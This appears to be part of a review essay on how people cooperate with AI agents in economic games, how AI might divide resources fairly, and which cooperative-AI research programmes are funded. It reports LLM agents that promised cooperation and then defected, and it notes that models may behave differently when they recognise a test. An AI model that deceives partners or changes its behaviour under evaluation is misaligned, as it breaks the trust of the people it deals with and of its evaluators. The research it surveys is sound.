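Most of these studies count a model as aligned if it makes the choice most people make, or gives about as much as they do on average. But a model can match the average without behaving as people do. According to *Altruism by age and social proximity*, about 20% of people give nothing in dictator games, and most of the rest give up to half. If 20 people out of 100 gave nothing and the other 80 each gave $35 out of $100, a model that always gave $28 would match their average, though none of them gave that amount.

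A researcher using a model in place of experimental participants therefore needs it to reproduce the spread of their choices. Copying that spread would be a mistake when allocating a kidney. If 17% of people favour one patient, a model that chose that patient 17% of the time would make a life-or-death decision depend on chance, even if everyone agreed that a lottery was inappropriate. The model would be more useful if it reported the disagreement and referred the case to whoever is responsible for deciding.

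A closer match to people's choices isn't always an improvement, because those choices can be biased. Some of Freedman's respondents, for instance, wanted a criminal record to count. The models that Parshakov and colleagues tested reproduced a difference between men's and women's giving, which would be useful in a simulation but a poor reason for an assistant to treat men and women differently. The human samples are also narrow. Han's participants, for example, were mostly from the United States and Canada.

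The alternative is to require the model to follow a stated principle. This makes its decisions easier to check and avoids copying every human prejudice, but someone has to choose the principle, and the model may not apply it correctly. For problems that can be written in numbers, conventional software is more reliable, as the Nash algorithm's perfect envy score shows. Cookson and colleagues suggest having a language model interpret what people say about the goods and an algorithm divide them. In the problem with three items, a model could help Ana, Ben and Chloe work out what each item is worth to them. The software would then give the 5 coins to Ben if they had agreed to equalize value, or to Chloe if they had agreed to avoid envy.

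## How do people respond when the partner or the decision-maker is an AI?

A division of resources that everyone has agreed on can still fail if people behave differently when a machine carries it out. Researchers have tested for this difference by telling participants that they are interacting with a machine and measuring how their behavior changes.

### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person, a pattern known as the machine penalty. It appears in games played for money and in traffic, where drivers give the right of way less often to self-driving cars than to other drivers. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), giving machines faces or emotional expressions has done little to reduce the penalty. Hiding that the partner is a machine works better, but it can amount to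 deception.

Wang and colleagues changed the machine's behaviour instead. They recruited 1,152 university students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new anonymous partner each round. Before each choice, the players exchanged messages twice and could promise whatever they liked. Some students played with other students, and the rest with agents built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The main results come from the half of the experiment in which students knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

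Each agent's instructions included a short description of one of three personas. Selfish agents aimed for the highest payoff for themselves, and cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own. Agents were never told to cooperate or defect, or to make or keep a promise.

| Partner | Partner's choices | Partner's promises | Students' cooperation, compared with human pairs |
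|---|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | Mostly cooperated | Sometimes broken | No reliable difference (0.11) |
| Cooperative agent | Almost always cooperated | Kept | Lower (0.52) |
| Selfish agent | Mostly defected | Often broken | Much lower (0.97) |

The numbers in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. Students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with one another, but they often took advantage of agents that always cooperated. They did the same when they knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans".

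### Broken promises

The successful agents were not fully honest. Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result, according to their written reasoning. The students often broke their word too, and more often with any kind of agent than with another student.

Across the three personas, students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and less with those that broke none or many. Wang and colleagues describe this relationship as a correlation, and it doesn't show that designers should build agents that lie. The agents that kept every promise were typically the cooperative ones, so comparing them with agents that broke a few promises largely means comparing two personas, which also differed in what they wrote. A better test would vary how often agents with the same persona break their promises. An agent could defect without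 deceiving anyone if it said openly that it would cooperate only if it expected its partner to.

Wang and colleagues think fair agents succeeded because they resembled people who are willing to cooperate, but only under certain conditions. They also paid students for correctly guessing how often other students had cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents guessed highest, even higher than students in human pairs. Those who had played with cooperative agents were divided over whether others would return kindness or exploit it. The guesses were more closely related to students' own cooperation than any other survey answer was. But students guessed after the game, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others had too.

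### Groups with one AI member

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human—AI Cooperation*, found no reliable evidence that people cooperated less when they knew one member of their group was an AI. In their online public goods game, 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three people and one simple program. Each player received 100 tokens a round and could contribute to a common fund, which grew by 50% before the group split it equally. About half of the participants believed that the fourth player was human, while the others knew it was an AI. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

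Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 under both labels. Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect of the label larger than about 4 tokens. The label also made no reliable difference when participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their group. The researchers conclude that people respond to what a group does, not to whether all its members are human.

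That conclusion may be too broad, because players saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had contributed. They also could not withhold money from the AI without withholding it from the two other people. For each token a player kept, those two people together lost 0.75 tokens, while the AI lost 0.375. Someone willing to exploit a machine might still have contributed to benefit the other people.

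The program's strategy also made surprisingly little difference. People who respond to what others give should contribute more alongside a program that gives 100 tokens every round than alongside one that gives nothing, but contributions largely overlapped across strategies. The study may have been too small to detect such differences, as Mutzner and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its 236 participants formed only about 80 groups, or roughly 13 for each combination of label and strategy.

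### Distrust or exploitation?

A low cooperation rate does not show why people defect. A player who expects the partner to defect may do the same only for self-protection, but one who expects the partner to cooperate and defects anyway is exploiting the partner.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) separated the two motives by also recording what participants expected their partners to do. In this Spanish laboratory study, people cooperated equally often with humans and artificial agents when they played only once, but less with the agents in repeated games. When they expected their partner to cooperate, they were more likely to exploit an agent than a human, even though the agent was playing on behalf of a person.

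These three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Who loses.** Defecting against a single agent affects only that agent and whoever owns its earnings, whereas in Mutzner's groups it always hurt other people.
- **Repetition.** A series of rounds gives people more opportunities to exploit a partner they have come to see as reliable.
- **Conversation.** Wang's agents could negotiate, while Mutzner's program followed a fixed rule and sent no messages.
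- **Population and date.** Wang's participants were students in China, while Mutzner and colleagues recruited a more varied group online. People who use chatbots daily may also treat an AI differently from people who have only read about one.

These studies used different games, countries and machines, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty is fading as people grow used to AI. Other recent evidence suggests it has not disappeared. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues at the University of Konstanz recruited more than 3,000 people for five two-player games. They found less trust and cooperation when people knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

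### Low offers from a machine

In the ultimatum game, people can be more willing to accept a low offer from an AI than from a human. In a 2026 study, Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza of University College Dublin offered participants 10 cents out of a dollar. According to TechRound, 49.2% accepted when the offer supposedly came from an AI, compared with 37.5% when it came from a human.

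The researchers think people see AI as guided by reason and so respond in a more calculating way. On a nine-point scale from feeling to reason, participants rated AI 8.35 and a typical human 4.33, according to PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*. But people may also see little point in refusing an offer when only a program would lose by it.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, varied whether a person received the algorithm's earnings. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm was designed to imitate people or to maximise its gains. But they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. An experiment that doesn't tell participants who receives the machine's money therefore leaves them to guess at something that can affect their choices.

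If the Dublin result holds outside the laboratory, a company could get customers or workers to accept low offers more often by having an AI make them instead of a manager. Their acceptance would not show that they thought the offers were fair.

### When others may consult AI

An AI can affect cooperation even when it isn't one of the players. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew whether others in their group could consult it. The study used a public goods game and a weakest-link game, in which a group's success depends on whoever makes the least effort. Knowing that others might use AI reduced contributions in the first game and effort in the second.

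Participants felt more distant from group members who might use AI, and they lowered their estimates of what others would contribute and what would be appropriate. But the share of conditional cooperators remained largely stable. Suppose a conditional cooperator contributes 80% of what she expects from others. If her expectation falls from 10 coins to 7, her contribution falls from 8 to 5.6. The fund shrinks even though her attitude to cooperation hasn't changed.

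This suggests that showing people what others actually contribute might help. In Mutzner's experiment, players saw the group's total after every round, which may have kept mistaken expectations from lasting. An experiment could test this by giving some of Atella-Suri and Kube's groups regular feedback and others none.

People may also resent those who benefit from using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites work by Lim and Schmälzle showing that people consider results achieved with AI less deserved. It proposes measuring this resentment with a money-burning game, in which participants can pay to destroy someone else's earnings. Some people destroy money in such games even without a grievance, so the design compares users of a language model with people who had no access to one.

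### Leaving cooperation to an agent

People who control an AI agent could have it cooperate on their behalf. Christoph Adami and colleagues at Michigan State University explored this in a simulation with no human participants, described in The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*. Simulated players took part in public goods games over 10,000 generations, and strategies that earned more became more common. AI agents replaced some of each player's neighbours.

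When players could set how cooperative the agents were, the players evolved to make the agents cooperate while defecting themselves, because this earned them more. Suppose Ana and Dan play with two agents, all four start with 10 coins, and whatever they contribute to a shared fund grows by 60% before being split equally. If only the agents contribute their coins, everyone receives 8 coins from the fund, and Dan, who kept his 10, ends up with 18. He would have 12 if he contributed too, and 10 if nobody did.

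This holds only if the agents aren't spending Dan's coins. If an agent spends its owner's money, cooperating through the agent costs the owner as much as cooperating in person. The danger is therefore greatest when someone else, such as an employer, pays the agent's costs.

The simulated players became more cooperative when the agents copied them, but not when the agents were forced always to cooperate. In the example, each coin that Dan contributes normally returns 0.4 coins to him. If both agents match him, three coins are contributed and he gets 1.2 back, so he gains by contributing even if he is selfish. In reality, agents may not observe people's behaviour accurately enough to copy it.

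In a simulation of the ultimatum game, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026, *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*) also found limits to unconditional generosity. 100 simulated people offered either 10% or 50%, another 100 responded, and both groups tended to imitate whoever earned more. AI agents that always offered half gave responders no reason to turn down low offers, whereas agents that refused low offers left the proposer with nothing. When the simulated people almost always imitated the higher earner, the generous agents had no effect, but about 58 refusing agents were enough to establish fair offers.

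An even more effective agent in Song's simulation offered half only to responders who would refuse anything less, and 10% to everyone else. This spread fairness at the lowest cost, but did so by underpaying people who would accept little. The model also assumed that the agent always knew what a responder would accept.

Experiments with real people show that delegation can also weaken honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the task by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. A vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. A person who sets an agent's goal in a shared fund could avoid responsibility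 in the same way, although free riding is not the same as lying about a die roll.

### Would people choose an AI to divide resources?

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money, and more than 60% chose the algorithm. Concern about biased decisions did not explain this choice. Participants also rated the human's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's, so a high rate of choosing an algorithm is poor evidence that people will be satisfied with its decisions.

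Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, found the opposite preference for a job application. Of 118 people recruited online, 76.7% would rather have a human resources manager than an AI decide whether to hire them, although they considered the AI more impartial. They also thought they had a better chance with the manager, and one participant explained that a machine "doesn’t take into account my charm".

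The two studies may disagree because a job applicant can hope to make a good impression, while redistribution offers fewer chances to influence the result. They also measured different things. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose who would redistribute money in an experiment, while Claudy's imagined applying for a job.

Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to imagine hiring, lay-off, university admission and loan decisions, and described the AI decision-maker as impartial and the human one as biased.

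| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It favoured them | 63% | 37% |
| It was against them | 19% | 81% |
| It could go either way | 37% | 63% |

The researchers asked participants which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan. Most people chose the biased human when the bias would help them, so these answers reflect self-interest more than a general commitment to impartiality. The row in which the bias could go either way is the closest to a judgment about procedures, since participants did not know whom the bias would help, much as in a choice behind the veil of ignorance.

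In a third study, Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them, without describing the AI as impartial. Of those who imagined being respected, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in both groups still preferred a human. An organisation introducing an AI allocator should therefore expect more resistance from people who have done well under its human managers than from those who feel overlooked.

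### After an unfair decision

When an AI divides something unfairly, people may think less of whoever benefits. Malte Jung's group at Cornell University had pairs of people play a version of Tetris while a person or an algorithm allocated the turns. *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* (Fleischman, 2023) reports that players who got fewer turns liked the other player less, even though that player had not made the decision. This happened whether a person or an algorithm allocated the turns. A test that measures only how people rate the allocator would miss this effect.

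The way designers present an AI can also affect how people respond to it. In an experiment by Cui and Yasseri (2026), teams of three solved a puzzle and a manager gave one member a bonus. Participants reacted more negatively when an AI manager presented as female denied them the bonus, although the decision was identical. Giving an AI allocator a human identity can therefore lead people to apply their prejudices to it.

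Unfair treatment by an AI may also make people less willing to act against unfairness by others. SDA Bocconi describes four experiments with 2,425 participants. In each, an AI or a human first gave the participant much less money or time than a third party. Participants then decided whether to punish a different person, who had treated someone else unfairly. Those treated unfairly by an AI punished that person less often than those treated unfairly by a human. In one experiment with 499 people, the rates were 11.7% and 18.7% (Zhang, 2024). The team ran two later experiments, one a year before the release of ChatGPT and one a year after, to check whether the effect depended on how familiar people were with AI.

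According to the Darden School of Business, the researchers suggest that people blame an AI less than a human for treating them unfairly, and so feel less driven to act against injustice. But *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* points out that nobody in these experiments dealt with a neutral or generous AI. The effect might therefore come from dealing with any AI, not specifically an unfair one.

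If people do blame machines less, complaints could fall after an organisation automates its decisions even if the decisions are no fairer. To judge fairness, the organisation would have to check the allocations and ask the people who received least what they thought of the results.

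## Which research programmes pursue this, and how do their aims differ?

A fairly small group of researchers produced much of the work described so far. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, for example, helped create the apple-picking agents, co-wrote the paper that gave cooperative AI its name, and advises the foundation that now funds the field. But the programmes aim to change different things. Some work on the rules that groups live under, others on AI agents, and one on people's willingness to help.

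### Cooperative AI

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a field of AI research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Besides agents that cooperate, they wanted tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software and reputation systems, and research that explains cooperation in general. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind.

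They list four things that cooperation requires and illustrate them with traffic. Suppose one car needs to cross several busy lanes. The driver of a second car has to recognize what the first is trying to do (understanding), perhaps from a signal (communication). The second driver may make room only if the first is sure to move on rather than stay in the lane (commitment). Congestion charges could make drivers better off overall (institutions).

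The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports this research, has a $15 million commitment from the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who both work at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes two strands of work, one to prevent the harm that advanced agents could cause by interacting and the other to build systems that help people cooperate.

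### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The foundation separates an agent's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). An agent in Ana's game might be capable of predicting the other players' contributions. Its propensities would determine whether it used that prediction to match them or to free ride.

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants that many capabilities are dual-use. An agent that can make binding commitments could promise to pay in 5 coins if Ben does, but it could also threaten to destroy Ben's coins unless he pays it. The foundation therefore favours research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion.

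The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists spite, vengefulness and valuing a particular idea of fairness as examples of propensities. Some propensities, such as a readiness to punish, can help or harm depending on the setting. The foundation doesn't want agents that help everyone unconditionally, because it expects few people to deploy an agent that others can exploit.

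Propensities are also hard to measure. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published in November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that testing language models on more prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help. The games are much simpler than real situations, and the models' training data probably describes them. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Current models are also poor at pursuing goals, so some may cooperate only because they haven't worked out how to gain by defecting. These objections apply to much of the evidence from GovSim and similar games.

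Tilli would instead test one property at a time with many different tasks, and separately study how each property affects outcomes when agents interact. The properties she lists include altruism, keeping promises even when doing so is disadvantageous, and willingness to punish on others' behalf. She cites the "What if everybody did that?" reasoning in GovSim as an example of a property that improves outcomes, though the prompt that introduced this reasoning also gave the agents the sustainable limit. A later version of her argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

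### Where the foundation's money goes

The first six grants below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list, and the last two come from an update (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

| Project | Recipients | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Develop the decision and game theory that advanced agents need to cooperate |
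| Action Explanation through Counterfactual Simulation | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | Model how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Emergent Norms for Sustainable Cooperation | Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | Study how self-interested agents develop norms, using GovSim and similar tests |
| Policy Aggregation | Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Combine several people's preferences into one policy for an AI |
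| Conceptualizing Collective Cooperative Intelligence | Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | Explain when learning agents cooperate although nobody designed them to |
| Designing Robust Cooperative AI Systems | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Find strategies that a leader can commit to so that others cooperate |
| AI Coercive Capabilities | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 Swedish kronor | Measure how well AI systems can coerce |
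| Other-Regarding Goals | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | Test whether examples of spite or similar motives in training data make a model more likely to acquire them |

Only one of the 12 grants on the 2024 list, Policy Aggregation, is mainly about reconciling what different people want. It received less than a tenth of the roughly $2.7 million the foundation awarded in dollars. Procaccia, who also worked on the food-donation system, planned to infer people's preferences from their behaviour and combine them by voting or with the Nash welfare function.

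Three of the foundation's seven listed advisers (Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques) have led or co-led projects that it funded. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it may favour questions that leading researchers already consider important.

A larger fund opened in June 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). ARIA is a UK public research agency. The fund offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million for work on the risks that arise when many agents with different owners interact. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, ways to monitor and control agents, and systems for identity, reputation and commitment. The call doesn't mention the fair division of resources. The foundation expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

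Its training programme covers similar concerns. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, including one who will study how agents coordinate covertly. The foundation is still interested in human cooperation, and in the summer of 2026 it published posts on AI for democracy and on letting AI representatives deliberate for people. The *safe multi agent scenarios* call from the Foresight Institute, another private funder, also invites work on agents that help people negotiate or find deals that benefit both sides.

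### Designing the rule

Tacchetti and colleagues want AI systems to act as "intelligent institutions" that propose new rules for groups of people. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from universities and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They turned to machine learning because conventional theory has fully solved only simple problems. Economists have known for decades how a seller can earn the most from auctioning one item, but have only partly solved the problem for two items and two bidders. A neural network can search through far more rules than a researcher could write by hand.

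The search is useful only if the designer can predict how people will react to a rule that nobody has tried. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in which designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need people's reactions to that rule to build the model. They compare models that imitate past behaviour with models that infer people's goals. Suppose Ana has paid in about 5 coins under every rule so far. The first kind of model will probably predict about 5 coins under a new rule too. The second might infer that she wants as many coins as possible, and predict that she will pay nothing if the new rule rewards that.

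Imitation can miss sudden changes in a group. For example, few people want a telephone until enough others have one, and then demand jumps, so early sales would be a poor guide to later ones. Inferring goals is also unreliable, because several goals can explain the same behaviour and people seldom make the choices that would distinguish them.

Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss what would make a learned rule legitimate. Designers have to decide whose preferences to collect and how to combine them. They could consult carefully chosen stakeholders, for instance, or select representatives by lot. The people affected should also be able to understand the rule, which may mean accepting a less powerful planner. Tacchetti and colleagues regard the research as a proof of concept and say that AI-designed rules are not ready for real use, especially in sensitive areas such as redistributing wealth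 or public health.

Designing a rule is useful only if someone has the authority to apply it. 412 Food Rescue can decide how to distribute its donations, but nobody sets the terms when one company's buying agent meets another company's selling agent. Designers there can change only their own agents or the systems the agents share. A cooperative agent then has to cope with others whose owners want them to be selfish, whereas a good rule can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

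Some researchers work on both approaches. Parkes, for example, co-wrote the deep mechanism design review and shared the foundation's grant to find strategies that lead others to cooperate. In that project, the leader can be the designer of a game or an agent playing in it.

### Making people more prosocial

In *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) proposed a field called prosocial computing, which would use machines to encourage people to make sacrifices to help others. This goal differs from improving joint welfare, which can happen without sacrifice, as when Ana and Ben make a trade that benefits them both.

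Paiva and her co-authors give the example of the bystander effect, in which people become less willing to help in an emergency when there are more witnesses. Witnesses may fear embarrassment, take other people's inaction as a guide, or leave it to someone else to help. The researchers ask whether a robot would make the problem worse by counting as another witness, or could prompt people to act. They propose to study such questions through simulations, economic games, virtual characters and social robots. Portugal's public science foundation and the European Union supported their work.

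When a machine divides money, players can compare their payouts and vote against its rule, but they may not notice that a robot's displays of empathy are making them more generous. Paiva and colleagues expect prosocial systems to compete with similar tools that serve only a few people's interests, such as bots that spread misinformation.

### Societies of people and machines

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) want to understand how cooperation and fairness will change over the long term as people and AI systems adapt to one another. Their agenda also covers AI's influence on culture, language, delegation and regulation, and how people and machines arrive at the same behaviour in different ways. Public funders in the United Kingdom, Belgium and Slovenia supported several of the researchers.

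Many of their models borrow from evolutionary biology. If x is the share of people who use a strategy, a standard equation is

rate of change of x = x × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff)

so a strategy spreads when it earns more than average. This helps explain how a few machines can affect a whole population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each and two constant defectors 10 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector gets 13 points and the tit-for-tat player 9. In a population of defectors, anyone who switches to tit for tat therefore earns less than the others (9 instead of 10).

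Now suppose that one in ten of everyone's partners is a machine that always plays tit for tat. Someone who switches to tit for tat can expect 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 9, or 11.1 points, while a defector can expect 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 10, or 10.3. Tit for tat now earns more, so it spreads among the people. In this game, that happens whenever machines make up more than one in 18 partners.

Han and colleagues warn that such models usually treat machines as independent, although one company may own many of them and could switch them all to defecting at once. The models also leave out differences in how people see AI, and the possibility that new transparency laws will change what people expect from it. Researchers do not yet know how to link experiments that last minutes with changes that take generations.

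### How do you pay a machine?

In experiments on human–machine cooperation, researchers can pay people what they earn in a game, but they have no agreed way to handle the machine's earnings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, more than 160 behavioural studies have handled this in very different ways. Some researchers give the money to a "token player", a person who collects it for the machine. Others tell participants that nobody gets it, or don't say what happens to it.

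Whether anyone collects the machine's earnings can change the game itself. Suppose a person plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a machine that cooperates. The person earns 3 coins by cooperating and 4 by defecting, but defecting cuts the machine's earnings from 3 coins to nothing. If a token player collects the machine's coins, defecting gains the person one coin and costs someone else three. If nobody collects them, defecting harms nobody and the game is no longer a social dilemma, so a low rate of cooperation would be poor evidence of prejudice against machines.

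The institute compared these arrangements in an online experiment. In the dictator game, having a token player nearly doubled people's willingness to share, compared with not telling them who would receive the money. Participants who were not told tended to assume whatever favoured themselves.

None of the options is neutral. A token player makes the experiment partly a test of how people treat the person behind the machine, and paying nobody removes the usual reason to be generous. A token player is probably the closest match to daily life, where most machines act for someone. But in daily life that is often a large company, and people may care less about its profits than about a fellow participant's earnings. Until researchers agree on a standard, they could run each experiment with more than one arrangement. At the least, they should report what they told participants, because otherwise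 readers can't compare the machine penalty across studies.

### Behaviour or principles

Koster, Procaccia and others use choices and votes to learn what people want. The project at the Centre for Human Progress also starts from human behaviour, but its leaders do not treat it as the final standard. Sydney Levine, a psychologist at New York University who also works part-time at Google DeepMind, and Michael Muthukrishna plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements. They will then use large simulations to test which incentives, norms and institutions from human societies help agents cooperate.

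History provides many examples of successful and failed cooperation, but the sanctions that keep people cooperating can also enforce food taboos, dress codes and harmful practices. An AI that learned only from behaviour could learn to enforce those too, so Levine and Muthukrishna want explicit standards of fairness.

Designers can use both kinds of evidence for different purposes. Even a planner with a fixed principle has to predict how people will react, and past behaviour is useful for that. The disagreement is over whether people's choices should also determine the planner's goal.

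### Cooperation or justice

Improving joint welfare doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Suppose Ana and Ben have 5 coins each if they don't cooperate and 20 in total if they do. Both would gain from an equal split, but also from a split of 14 and 6. Dafoe and colleagues recognize the related danger that people or machines may cooperate to exclude others.

Cooperation can also succeed in a way the participants dislike, which the success rate alone would not show. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when their members delegated the decisions to artificial agents, but the gains were very unequal. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, perhaps because of that inequality.
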